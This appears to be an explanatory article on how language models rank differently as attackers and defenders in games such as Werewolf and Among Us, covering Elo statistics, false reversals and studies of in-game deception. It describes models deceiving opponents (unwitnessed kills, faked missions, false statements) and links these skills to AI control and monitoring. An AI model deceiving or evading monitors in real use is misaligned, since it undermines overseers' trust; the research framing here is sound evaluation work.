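# When AI models rank differently as attacker and defender in the same task

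## What does it mean for a ranking to reverse between roles?

Werewolf is a party game in which a few hidden wolves try to survive the villagers' votes. *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, a benchmark report by the French start-up Foaster.ai, rated the language model Kimi-K2 above Grok-4 as a wolf (1168 to 1134) but below it as a villager (1091 to 1312).

Contests between models have become a common way to measure AI. A fixed test stops separating models once the best ones answer nearly every question correctly, whereas opponents get harder to beat as models improve. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for the Kaggle platform of the same name, where models play chess, poker and Werewolf against each other. The two sides in chess have almost the same job, but in many other contests one model sells and another buys,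 or one breaks into software that another has tried to repair.

A role is one side of such a task, with its own goal, information and permitted actions. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) adapts the video game of that name for language models, with five crewmates and two impostors per game. All players can move, speak, vote, report a body, call a meeting and check a security camera. Only crewmates can complete tasks, and only impostors can kill, fake a task or travel through the vents. An impostor knows its own identity, which the crewmates have to infer.

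A role-specific rating is a score computed only from the games in which a model played one role. It can be as simple as a success rate, provided it is clear what counts as success. In *The Token Games* (2026), models set each other puzzles, and the solver role has two scores. One is the share of valid puzzles that the model solved. The other also credits the solver whenever the opponent forfeits by posing an invalid puzzle, so a model can score higher just by facing opponents that often pose invalid puzzles.

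Role advantage is the edge a role gives to whichever model plays it, so it does not rank one model above another. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) notes in a survey of the games on Kaggle's platform that the first player in Four in a Row can force a win on the standard board. It also cites data showing that the first mover won 61.6% of 2,424 games of Dark Hex, a board game with hidden stones.

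A rank reversal occurs when model A outranks model B in one role and B outranks A in another, against comparable opponents. The Werewolf ratings above fit this definition, but that alone doesn't rule out chance.

The distinction matters for safety because skill at deceiving or breaking in indicates what harm a model could do, while skill at detecting or repairing indicates how far people could rely on it to guard against other models. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues point out that researchers can use Werewolf to study the same model as both a deceiver and a safeguard. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso connect crewmate performance to AI control, which means monitoring and restricting models that may be untrustworthy. One test could serve both purposes if models ranked the same in both roles. When the rankings differ, an evaluator who tests only the defending role, or who averages the two, may place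 a dangerous attacker below a harmless all-rounder and misjudge which of them has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger safeguards are required.

### From ratings to chances of winning

Most of the contests in question use Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has one number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the result:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

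Players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A 100-point lead raises that to 64%, a 200-point lead to 76%, and a 400-point lead to 91%, or odds of ten to one. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so one player's rating can be fixed at any value. *The Token Games* fixes one model at 1000, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set their weakest chess player to zero.

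Ratings can also be updated after each game. A player's new rating is R + K(S − E), where R is the old rating, S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E is the chance of winning that the formula gave beforehand, and K sets the size of the step. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso use K = 32, so an impostor gains 16 points for winning an even game and about 3 for winning a game it was given a 91% chance of winning. They keep two ratings per model, a deception Elo from its games as impostor and a detection Elo from its games as crewmate. They compute an impostor's expected result from the average rating of the crewmates it faced.

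Log-odds make the rest of this discussion easier. If a player wins with probability p, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). They are zero for an even game, positive for a favourite and negative for an underdog. Elo ratings are log-odds on a stretched scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows that one unit of log-odds equals 400/ln(10), or about 173.7 Elo points. A player one unit ahead wins 73% of the time.

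### A model with separate attack and defence skills

Suppose that each model has two skills, a for attack and d for defence. When model i attacks and model j defends, let

log-odds that i wins = a_i − d_j + r

where r is the role advantage, positive if the rules favour attackers and negative if they favour defenders. "Attacker" is only a label here. It can stand for the wolf, the impostor or the seller, and in a team game a and d describe how well a whole side does when one model fills it.

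Ordinary Elo is the special case with one skill per model. A single-number rating therefore requires a_i = d_i for every model, or a gap between them that is the same for all models, which r can absorb. Plomecka and colleagues give each model one strength per game, although their scheduler treats "i against j" and "j against i" as distinct match-ups because seat or role can matter. They acknowledge a similar limit on their combined leaderboard, which assumes that one strength can summarise performance across all ten games.

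An overall rating can hide the difference between a model's roles. In the opening example, the technology news site The Decoder reported Kimi-K2's overall Werewolf rating as 1130, the midpoint of its 1168 as a wolf and its 1091 as a villager. A model rated 1130 in both roles would have the same overall rating.

Kimi-K2's ratings of 1168 as a wolf and 1091 as a villager do not, however, show that it is a better wolf than villager. Adding one unit to every model's d and one unit to r leaves every predicted result unchanged, so the data cannot determine the level of attack skill relative to defence skill. That level has to be chosen, for instance by setting both averages to the same value. The choice does not affect comparisons between models in the same role. A reversal is therefore defined by comparing two models as wolves and then the same two as villagers, rather than by comparing one model's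 wolf and villager ratings.

Role advantage can easily be mistaken for a reversal. Suppose model X has a = 0.6 and d = 0.6, model Y has a = 0 and d = 0, and the rules strongly favour defenders, with r = −1.5 (about 260 Elo points).

| Game | Log-odds for the attacker | Attacker wins | Defender wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| X attacks Y | 0.6 − 0 − 1.5 = −0.9 | 29% | 71% |
| Y attacks X | 0 − 0.6 − 1.5 = −2.1 | 11% | 89% |

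The defender is likely to win both games, but X is the stronger model in both roles. It wins 29% of its attacks, compared with 11% for Y, and holds 89% of its defences, compared with 71% for Y. The winner changes between the games entirely because of r, but someone who looked only at the winners might report that the ranking depends on the role.

### What self-play, paired games and common opponents can show

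In the example, we knew a and d because we made them up. An evaluator sees only the results, and can infer different things from them depending on which models played each other. In self-play, copies of one model fill every role, while in cross-play, different models fill the opposing roles.

The simplest fair form of cross-play is a pair of games with the roles swapped. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues have each pair of models play 20 chess games with one colour and 20 with the other, and in poker they deal every sequence of hands twice, with seats and cards exchanged. Under the attack–defence model, the difference between the two directions is

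(a_i − d_j + r) − (a_j − d_i + r) = (a_i + d_i) − (a_j + d_j)

Swapping roles cancels the role advantage, as intended, but the comparison then combines each model's attack skill (a) and defense skill (d). It shows which model has the larger a + d, but not whether that model's lead comes from attack, defense or both.

This limit does not depend on the formula. If X wins 60% of its attacks on Y, and Y wins 40% of its attacks on X, then X successfully defends 60% of the time and Y 40%, because one model's failed attack is the other's successful defence. The model with the better attacking record in a two-model match therefore also has the better defending record, so the match cannot show a reversal even if one exists.

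Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 400 games of *Among Us* with Llama 3.3 and Phi-4 as impostors and crewmates, and report that Llama was better as an impostor and Phi-4 better as a crewmate. If every game had pitted one model against the other, the results could not have ranked Llama higher in one role and Phi-4 higher in the other. Either some games had the same model on both sides, which random role assignment would allow, or "better" compares each model with itself across roles, in which case the comparison again includes role advantage.

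Self-play cannot show which of two models is better at attack or defence. When a model attacks its own copy, the log-odds are a_i − d_i + r, so a very strong model and a very weak one produce the same result, r, if each has a = d. Self-play doesn't isolate r either, because the result also depends on the difference between the model's own attack and defence abilities.

Self-play does help in comparing rules. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro Preview control all eight players in 500 games of Werewolf under each of several rule sets. Villagers won 73.4% of games under the standard rules, and 56.7% after changes that included banning the doctor from protecting itself or protecting the same player on consecutive nights. With the wolves as attackers, that moves a − d + r from about −1.0 to −0.3. If the new rules didn't affect the model's two skills, the whole shift of roughly 0.75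 units, or 130 Elo points, is a change in r. That assumption is doubtful, since villagers who can rely less on the doctor have to argue better. The absolute figures are even less informative because the baseline win rate varies with the model used for self-play, as Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues caution.

To show a reversal, an evaluator has to compare two models in the same role against the same opponents. If i and k both attack defender j, the difference in their log-odds is a_i − a_k, because d_j and r are the same in both games. Likewise, if both defend against the same attacker, the difference depends only on their defence skills. For example, suppose there is no role advantage and three models play: a specialist attacker P (a = 1, d = 0), a specialist defender Q (a = 0, d = 1) and a common opponent Z (a = d = 0.5).

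| Test | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Wins when attacking Z | 62% | 38% |
| Wins when defending against Z | 38% | 62% |
| Wins when attacking the other (P or Q) | 50% | 50% |
| Attacking side's wins in self-play | 73% | 27% |

Only the games against Z establish the reversal. P and Q tie overall in their paired games, as would two models that matched each other in both roles. The self-play figures differ widely, but they don't establish a reversal either, because a model with a = 3 and d = 2 would also produce 73% in self-play and would beat Q's record in both roles.

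An evaluator can detect a reversal by combining self-play with paired games. P's defence faces P's own attack in self-play and Q's attack in the paired games, so it serves as a common opponent for comparing the two attacks. If a is attack skill and d is defence skill, paired games give the gap between the models in a + d, and self-play gives the gap in a − d. Half the sum of these two gaps is the gap in attack skill, and a reversal exists exactly when the gap in a − d is the larger of the two in size. The method assumes that a model plays against its own copy as it would against any other opponent. This may fail if, for instance, a wolf's phrasing seems natural to villagers that write the same way. Using a separate opponent such as Z avoids that problem.

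All of this arithmetic assumes that skills add up. Under the attack–defence model, P's edge over Q as an attacker is the same, in log-odds, against every defender. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) criticises ordinary Elo on the same ground. Elo requires the log-odds of A beating B and of B beating C to sum to those of A beating C, and it can put players in the wrong order even in a game where a consistent order exists. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) finds that real game data depart from Elo's assumptions but that Elo still predicts results well. The additive model is therefore a reasonable first tool, but results against one common opponent are weak evidence. If P attacks better than Q against Z but worse than Q against a fourth model, there is no single attacking order for the defending order to reverse, and any ranking depends on which opponents the evaluator chose.

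## How can a real reversal be told apart from chance?

Even when common opponents make the comparison fair, models will rarely rank in the same order as attackers and as defenders. Some pairs change order because skill in one role only partly predicts skill in the other, and some because the models played too few games. A single reversed pair is therefore weak evidence, and an evaluator needs to know how many reversals to expect.

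### How many pairs should change order

Suppose the models' scores in two roles are jointly normal, so that a plot of one against the other forms an oval cloud, densest in the middle. If the correlation between the scores is ρ, then

share of pairs in opposite orders = arccos(ρ) / π

This follows from comparing two models picked at random. Let x be the gap between them in one role and y the gap in the other, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. These gaps also have correlation ρ, so y = ρx + √(1 − ρ²)·z, where z is standard normal and independent of x. If x and z are plotted as a point on a plane, every direction from the origin is equally likely. The sign of x changes across one line through the origin, and the sign of y changes across another, at an angle of arccos(ρ) to the first. The models change order when x and y have opposite signs, which happens in two wedges between the lines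 that together cover 2·arccos(ρ) of the circle's 2π radians.

*Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) gives an equivalent formula for Kendall's tau, known as Greiner's relation. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

The share of model pairs that change order between roles falls slowly as the correlation between attacker and defender scores rises. It is 50% at ρ = 0, 33% at 0.5, 25% at 0.71 (about the correlation between impostor and crewmate scores in *Among Us*) and still 14% at 0.9. Ten models form 45 pairs, so about 11 pairs would change order at 0.71.

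Most of these reversals are between models that are nearly tied. When scores in the two roles have a correlation of 0.71, two models a quarter of a standard deviation apart in one role change order in the other 43% of the time, compared with 8% for models two standard deviations apart. A reversal is therefore much more surprising when the gap is wide in both roles than when it is narrow in either.

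The correlation between the two roles is uncertain when there are few models. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.71 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.15 to 0.93, which corresponds to a range from 45% of model pairs changing order down to 12%. A few very weak models can also raise the correlation, because they rank below the strong ones in both roles.

### How noise creates false reversals

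The formula gives the share of true reversals if the scores are true skills. Measured scores also contain luck. Their reliability is the share of the variation between models that reflects real differences, so it is 1 for perfect measurement and 0 for pure noise. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how this affects a correlation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability in role 1 × reliability in role 2)

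*Towards the Validation of Executive Functioning Assessments* gives an example in which two measures with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70 have an observed correlation of 0.50, which implies a true correlation of 0.67. If these measures were models' attacker and defender scores, a third of model pairs would appear to change order between roles, while 27% actually would.

Noise can also make models appear to reverse when they don't. If the true correlation is 1, every model has the same rank in both roles. But with a reliability of 0.71 in each role, the observed correlation would be 0.71, and a quarter of pairs of models would appear to reverse.

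The number of games largely determines reliability. The table below assumes that models' true win rates average 50% with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and that luck in one role is independent of luck in the other.

| Games per model in each role | Reliability | Apparent reversals if none are real | Apparent reversals if 25% are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 33% | 38% |
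| 250 | 0.71 | 25% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 14% | 28% |
| 5,000 | 0.98 | 6% | 25% |

At 100 games, a field with no reversals and a field where a quarter of pairs reverse look almost the same.

Using Spearman's formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation can give a result that is far off. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* simulated psychological tests of self-control with a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1.

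A more robust check is to split each model's games in each role at random into two halves and rank the models on each half. If the two wolf halves put a pair of models in different orders as often as a wolf half and a villager half do, there is no sign that the roles differ. The correlation between halves, h, also gives the reliability of the full set, 2h/(1 + h), so a correlation of 0.5 implies a reliability of 0.67.

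Evaluators can also recompute the rankings with fewer games and see how the share of reversed pairs changes. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* took this approach with psychological data, drawing 1,000 random subsamples at each of several levels of reliability, and found that low reliability tended to make the observed correlation lower than the true one. If the share of reversed pairs in a tournament keeps falling as more games are included, some of the remaining reversals are probably noise too.

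### How many games a reversal takes

For one particular pair of models, the question becomes whether each of the two gaps is real. Suppose one model wins 55% of its games in a role and another wins 50% against the same opponents. The number of games that each model needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real gap, called the power, at 80%. With win rates of 0.55 and 0.50, n is about 1,560 games per model in that role. Detecting a ten-point gap requires about 385 games per model, and a two-point gap about 9,800.

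The two leads that make up a reversal can differ greatly in size, as they did for Kimi-K2 and Grok-4 in Werewolf. Kimi-K2 led as a wolf by 34 Elo points, almost exactly the difference between winning 55% and 50% of games. Grok-4 led as a villager by 221 points, or 78% against 50%, which takes only about 40 games to detect. The villager lead could therefore be well established while the wolf lead, without which there is no reversal, could still be due to chance.

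A reversal requires a real gap in each role. If the tests in the two roles are independent and each has 80% power, the chance of detecting both gaps is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. An evaluator with 1,560 games per model in each role would therefore miss more than a third of real reversals of this size. Detecting both gaps 80% of the time takes about 2,050 games per model in each role.

A statistically significant gap in one role and a non-significant gap in the other do not establish a reversal. Model A may clearly beat B as an attacker while there is too little data on defence to tell which is better, or A may lead in both roles, by a lot in one and a little in the other.

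An evaluator who searches many pairs for reversals needs still more games. Requiring two significant gaps in opposite directions keeps the chance of a false reversal in any one pair at or below about 2.5%. The chance is highest when a pair has a large real gap in one role and none in the other. Across 45 such pairs, an evaluator would expect about one false reversal. Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate by 45, a standard correction, raises the number of games needed for a five-point gap from 1,560 to about 3,350.

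These figures count independent games. Two wolves controlled by the same model win or lose together, so they provide one result. Hands of poker can also depend on each other if the players remember earlier ones. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore bootstrap whole 100-hand episodes, which means they draw many new samples of episodes from the data, with repeats allowed, and see how much the result varies. Resampling single hands would treat related hands as separate evidence and could make the intervals too narrow.

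### Rankings that depend on the opponents

Playing more games does not settle which of two models is better if the answer depends on their opponents. Suppose attacker P wins 60% of its games against defender Z and 40% against defender W, while attacker Q wins 50% against each. A million games would shrink the confidence intervals around these win rates to almost nothing, but P would still rank above Q against Z and below Q against W.

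When the players meet each other directly, the same problem can appear as a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes one among Go programs. A version of AlphaGo with a value network, which judges positions, won 70% of its games against a version with a policy network, which proposes moves. The policy version won all its games against another program, Zen, but Zen won 60% of its games against the value version. Elo ratings put the policy version first and Zen last, so they gave the wrong favourite in two of the three match-ups.

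Switching to another popular rating system doesn't necessarily solve this. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* points out that Glicko and TrueSkill also give each player a single measure of skill. Balduzzi and colleagues instead give each player a rating and an extra pair of numbers (u, v), and add u_i·v_j − v_i·u_j to the log-odds that player i beats player j. This term lets the model represent a cycle in which each of three players has an edge over the next. With it, the model picks the right favourite in all three Go match-ups.

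Their framework also covers agents facing a set of tasks, which fits games with distinct roles. Attackers go in the rows of a table, defenders go in the columns, and each cell holds the log-odds for that pairing. After centring the whole table on zero, subtracting the row and column averages leaves what the attack–defence model, with its one skill per role, cannot explain. Large remainders that persist as more games are played are a sign that the ranking of attackers may change depending on which defenders they face.

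Duplicate opponents can distort a ranking too. In another example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 99% of the time, so all three agents have the same average log-odds of winning. Adding a second copy of C moves B's average to 1.15 and A's to −1.15. That puts B about 400 Elo points ahead of A, even though A still beats B 99% of the time. Near-copies are common in pools of language models because companies release families of related models. The eight models in the Werewolf tournament run by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues came from four companies, two from each.

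Nash averaging, the remedy that Balduzzi and colleagues propose, chooses the weights on opponents by solving a game. Two imaginary players each pick a mix of agents to try to beat the other's mix. At equilibrium, neither can gain by changing its mix, and an agent's score is its average log-odds of winning against the equilibrium mix. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. Copies of an agent then share the original's weight, so adding them doesn't change the scores.

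Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method's equilibrium can jump after a small change in the results. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, object that the method may judge agents on just a few tasks and offers no way to give important tasks more weight. Safety evaluators often do consider some tasks more important, since the attack that matters most may be the one against the defender that people actually use.

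Nash averaging was also designed for two-sided contests, but a game of Werewolf has eight players and several roles. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) offers a more general method that copies do not affect. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) extends equilibrium ratings to games with any number of players, including games where one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues apply that approach to Werewolf. One imaginary player chooses a role, and two others choose models. The model players try to outperform each other in that role, and the role player gains when the gap between them is large. The final rating therefore gives more weight to roles where the models' performance differs more.

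The Werewolf method starts from each model's win rate in a role, pooled over all opponents. It can therefore separate a wolf's results from a villager's, but it cannot detect that a wolf does better against some villagers than against others. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) comes closer to doing both, with ratings that can vary by context and still allow for cycles. Its real-world tests used language-model benchmarks and simulated highway driving, so its value for games with opposing roles remains unknown.

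Cycles can also arise by chance. In 1,000-game samples from their Werewolf data, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found an average of 2.048 cycles among the eight models. Samples as large as the full data set of 31,472 games averaged 0.047 cycles, and the full data set had none. Someone with only 1,000 games might well have concluded that Werewolf skill is circular. However, these comparisons combine all the roles, so they do not rule out that the ranking of models as wolves depends on which models play the villagers.

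### When opponents' errors decide the ranking

A model can also rise in a ranking because its opponents break the rules. In MindGames, a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, 76 teams entered 944 agents in four text games. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 29,571 games played. One of the four text games, Secret Mafia, has two mafia members, a doctor, a detective and two ordinary villagers. A player who makes two invalid votes in a row is eliminated.

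In the final stage, 50.3% of the 882 Secret Mafia games contained at least one invalid action. The top agent in the division for small open models made errors in 4 of its 130 games, while its opponents made errors in 129. Opponents' errors ended 61 of those games. Across the top agents, games that ended this way lasted fewer than three turns on average instead of the usual 8 to 12, leaving little time to deceive or detect anyone. Wang and colleagues conclude that the leaderboard measured robustness to other agents' failures more than skill at social deduction.

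Errors like these could produce a false reversal, because different roles require different actions. In 45 cases an agent tried to protect a player who had already left the game, a mistake the doctor can make but the mafia cannot. An agent that loses track of who is still playing may therefore score badly on the village side without being any worse at spotting liars. Dropping the flawed games would not fully solve the problem, because only one of the top agent's 130 games was free of errors, and the games that remain generally over-represent careful opponents.

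The mafia side also won more often. One team reported that its agent won 88–96% of its games as mafia, while design changes raised the agent's win rate as a villager from 16% to 60%. Each game gives less information about skill when one side usually wins. Measuring a small Elo gap takes about 3.4 times as many games at a 92% win rate as at 50%, so playing the same number of games in each role may not give equal precision.

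Results also depended on which opponents an agent faced. During the qualifying stage, some agents inflated their ratings by repeatedly beating weak agents that the organisers kept online. In the final, the leader of the small-model division had a TrueSkill rating of 27.2 and won 73% of its games, while the leader of the unrestricted division had a rating of 13.9 but won 83%. Because the two divisions had different opponents, neither measure shows which agent was better.

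Wang and colleagues provide reference opponents with fixed ratings for testing newcomers. In Secret Mafia, each newcomer plays 96 games against the same four opponents, which gives its overall win rate a margin of about ±10 percentage points. It plays as mafia in only about 32 of those games, so the margin for its mafia win rate is about ±17 points. The margin for the difference between two newcomers' mafia win rates is about ±24 points. Using the same opponents makes the comparison fairer, but 96 games per newcomer can confirm only a very large reversal.

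### What a study has to report

A claimed reversal is credible only if the study reports:

- **Games:** how many separate games each model played in each role, without counting several seats or hands from one game as independent.
- **Both gaps:** the difference between the two models in each role, with confidence intervals that lie on opposite sides of zero.
- **Selection:** how many pairs the researchers compared, and whether they chose this pair before seeing the results.
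- **Reliability:** how closely two random halves of the games agree within each role.
- **Opponents:** results against each opponent, so that readers can check whether the reversal survives without any one of them or its near-copies.
- **Errors:** invalid moves and forfeits in each role, by the model and by its opponents.

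## Do the best impostors in Among Us also make the best crewmates?

Three studies of *Among Us* seem to disagree on this question, and none reports all the evidence needed to show that model rankings reverse between the two roles. The most direct test, with 12 models, found that good impostors were usually good crewmates too. An older study found that reasoning models were relatively better at deceiving than at detecting, and a third found that impostors' win rates had little to do with deception. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the researchers filled the teams and what players had to do to win.

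A game alternates between a task phase, when impostors try to kill crewmates unseen, and meetings, when surviving players discuss who the impostors are and vote on whether to eject someone. Crewmates win by ejecting every impostor or completing all their tasks. Impostors win by killing until crewmates no longer outnumber them, or by lasting until time runs out.

Either side can win without the skill researchers want to measure. A crew can finish its tasks without identifying an impostor, and an impostor can hide until the end without misleading anyone. Win rates therefore measure deception and detection only to the extent that those skills decide the games.

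### Did reasoning models deceive better than they detected?

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso published the oldest of the three studies in April 2025, so its models are now well behind the frontier. They ran 2,054 seven-player games and filled the seats at random from 18 models, so each model played about 228 times as an impostor and 571 times as a crewmate. The best impostors were reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, trained with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful outputs. As crewmates, these models did little better than smaller and older ones. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded that progress at the frontier was improving deception more than detection.

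Random seating could produce this pattern by itself. An impostor is one of two players on its side and a crewmate is one of five, so a model affects the result more as an impostor. Suppose a side's strength is the average strength of its members, and a model is 200 Elo points better than average in both roles. It lifts its side by 100 points as an impostor but only 40 as a crewmate, and its two ratings will settle about that far above average. The model then looks better at deceiving than at detecting, although it is equally good at both.

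Weak models would show the opposite pattern, with deception ratings further below average than their detection ratings. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso compared the two ratings by drawing a line with a slope of 1 through the two averages. If seats matter as just described, strong models will tend to fall on the deception side of that line whatever their training. Rescaling the ratings to the same spread would remove most of the effect. The plot also has no confidence intervals, so it does not show how many models fall clearly on one side.

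Their second piece of evidence is the 400-game comparison in which Llama 3.3 did better as an impostor and Phi-4 did better as a crewmate. They link this to Llama's larger size, but two models are too few to establish a trend with size. The sample is also small. Even if the researchers divided the games evenly among the four possible pairings, each model played only 200 games in each role, which is enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 14 percentage points or more.

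### Twelve models in both roles

In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided the seating problem by giving one model control of a whole side. They built a Minecraft version of the game for models that process images as well as text. Each game had two impostors and six crewmates. Each of 12 models played the impostors against every model, including itself, as the crewmates, with two games in each of four set-ups. This made 1,152 games, or 96 per model in each role, and every model faced the same opponents.

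Models that won more often as impostors also tended to win more often as crewmates (correlation 0.71). The table below gives win rates calculated from the study's match-up results. The last two columns split the crewmate games by how the researchers set up the crew.

| Model | Impostor | Crewmate | Crewmate, set-up 1 | Crewmate, set-up 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 82% | 85% | 79% |
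| Kimi K2.5 | 67% | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66% | 78% | 79% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59% | 64% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58% | 34% | 2% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 23% | 25% | 21% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 55% | 45% | 50% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 51% | 44% | 73% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 49% | 43% | 44% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 36% | 48% | 58% | 38% |
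| Qwen3.5-9B | 36% | 5% | 2% | 8% |

Models' win rates ranged from 5% to 82% as crewmates, but only from 36% to 71% as impostors. They therefore differed more as crewmates, the reverse of what Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found. This may be because random seating hid differences between crewmates in the earlier study, although the models and the game also changed.

With only 12 models, the correlation is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.91. Leaving out Qwen3.5-9B, which did badly in both roles, lowers the correlation to about 0.6, while correcting for the noise from having only 96 games per role raises it to about 0.82.

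Even so, 15 of the 66 pairs of models change order between the roles, close to the quarter expected from a correlation of 0.71. Most of these pairs are nearly tied in at least one role. The clearest exception is GPT-5 and Gemma 4 26B. GPT-5 won more often than Gemma as an impostor (57% of games to 36%) but less often as a crewmate (23% to 48%). This is the only one of the 15 pairs in which each gap is statistically significant on its own. The impostor gap would not pass a strict correction for searching 66 pairs, so the reversal is worth retesting but not yet established.

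The last two columns of the table show a larger problem. Ahn and colleagues varied the harness, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control code that let a model act as an agent. In set-up 1, a separate call to a language model updated the crewmate's beliefs about every player after each step, and the crewmate chose its actions one step at a time. In set-up 2, the crewmate had only a record of recent steps but followed a longer-term plan. The impostors' harness also differed somewhat between the two halves.

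GPT-5 mini's crewmate win rate rose from 2% under set-up 1 to 67% under set-up 2, while Gemma 4 31B's fell from 73% to 15%. Each figure comes from 48 games, so luck cannot explain such large changes. Across all 12 models, crewmate win rates under the two set-ups correlate at only 0.47. Impostor and crewmate win rates correlate at 0.49 under set-up 1 and 0.71 under set-up 2. Changing the set-up therefore altered the crewmate rankings at least as much as changing the role altered the rankings within a set-up.

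Whether two models swap ranks between roles can depend on the harness. GPT-5 mini was slightly ahead of Gemma 4 31B as an impostor, but as a crewmate it was far behind under set-up 1 and far ahead under set-up 2. An evaluator who had tried only one set-up would have reported either a large reversal or none, and would have attributed the result to the models.

When Ahn and colleagues had GPT-5 mini reason longer as an impostor, its win rate fell from 58% to 21% over 24 games. It repeatedly planned to wait until no witness was near before killing, which gave the crewmates time to finish their tasks. The test covered only one model, but it gives reason to doubt that more reasoning always makes a better impostor.

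### How the crewmates won

In the Minecraft game, each crewmate has three missions, and dead crewmates can keep working on theirs as ghosts. Before comparing the 12 models, Ahn and colleagues had two models play 192 games against copies of themselves. Crewmates won 105 of those games, 98 by completing missions and 7 by voting out both impostors. GPT-4.1 mini's crews won 55 of their 96 games, none by voting. That model has the third-highest crewmate win rate in the table above, so a model can evidently rank high as a crewmate in this game with little skill at spotting impostors.

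Ahn and colleagues report the 12-model comparison as win rates and don't separate crewmate wins by missions from wins by votes. A follow-up experiment suggests that missions decided many of those games as well. The researchers trained one version of Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest crewmate, on the games that crewmates had won in the comparison, and another only on votes that had correctly picked an impostor. Each version then played 16 games against each of three impostor models.

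| Qwen3.5-9B as crewmate | Games won, of 48 | Impostors ejected, of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 24 |
| Trained on winning games | 23 | 21 |
| Trained on correct votes | 11 | 32 |

Training on winning games nearly tripled the model's wins, but it ejected slightly fewer impostors than before. Because a win by voting requires two ejections, at least 13 of its 23 wins must have come from missions. Training on correct votes led to more ejected impostors but only three more wins. The samples are small, but the model mainly learned how to complete missions from the winning crews.

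The correlation of 0.71 may therefore reflect skill at killing and completing missions more than skill at deceiving and detecting. Killing and completing missions both require navigating a three-dimensional world, which these models did poorly without help. When the researchers limited impostors to a first-person view, without a list of other players' last known positions, the impostors killed nobody in 10 games. Crewmates with the same restriction also struggled to navigate and complete missions. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that a game with such demands may favour models with good general skills, whichever role they play. The two roles might have less in common in a game that consists mostly of talk.

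### Does winning as an impostor take deception?

The impostors in the Minecraft game also won largely through what they did outside meetings. Ahn and colleagues identified 23 kinds of deceptive act and had a language model label them in the game logs. In the 192 games of the first experiment, the acts most strongly associated with winning were killing with no witness nearby (a correlation of 0.43) and fleeing afterwards (0.41). False statements as a group had a much weaker association (0.16).

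Impostors can deceive without speaking by faking missions. In the 12-model comparison, the three best impostors faked missions an average of 12.6 times per game, compared with 1.9 times for the three worst. Kimi K2.5, the second-best impostor, did this less than the other two in the top three and relied more on false statements in meetings. The researchers caution that faking missions and moving efficiently may partly reflect general skill at the game.

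Asking the other players what they believe is a more direct way to measure deception. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, did this in AmongUs-X, a text version of the game. The experiments covered 21 models and 8,718 games, of which 1,920 were self-play and 6,798 were cross-play.

At each meeting, the software asked every living player for the probability that each other player was an impostor. It asked once before anyone spoke and again after the discussion, just before the vote. Two scores follow from the answers:

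detection = 1 − average of (stated probability − truth)²

deception = average of (crewmates' suspicion before − their suspicion after)

Truth is 1 for an impostor and 0 for a crewmate, so a perfect detector scores 1. The deception score is how much crewmates' suspicion of a particular impostor falls during the discussion. If they give it a 30% chance of being an impostor before the discussion and 40% afterwards, the impostor scores −0.10.

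In cross-play, models' ratings as crewmates had a correlation of 0.81 with their detection scores. Their ratings as impostors had a correlation of only 0.22 with their deception scores, and 0.47 with a measure that combines kills and survival. In self-play, all 21 models had negative average deception scores, from −0.005 to −0.167, which means that crewmates suspected the impostors more after a meeting than before it. Mirakhor concludes that impostors won by killing and surviving rather than by changing crewmates' beliefs, and that ratings based on wins cannot measure deception.

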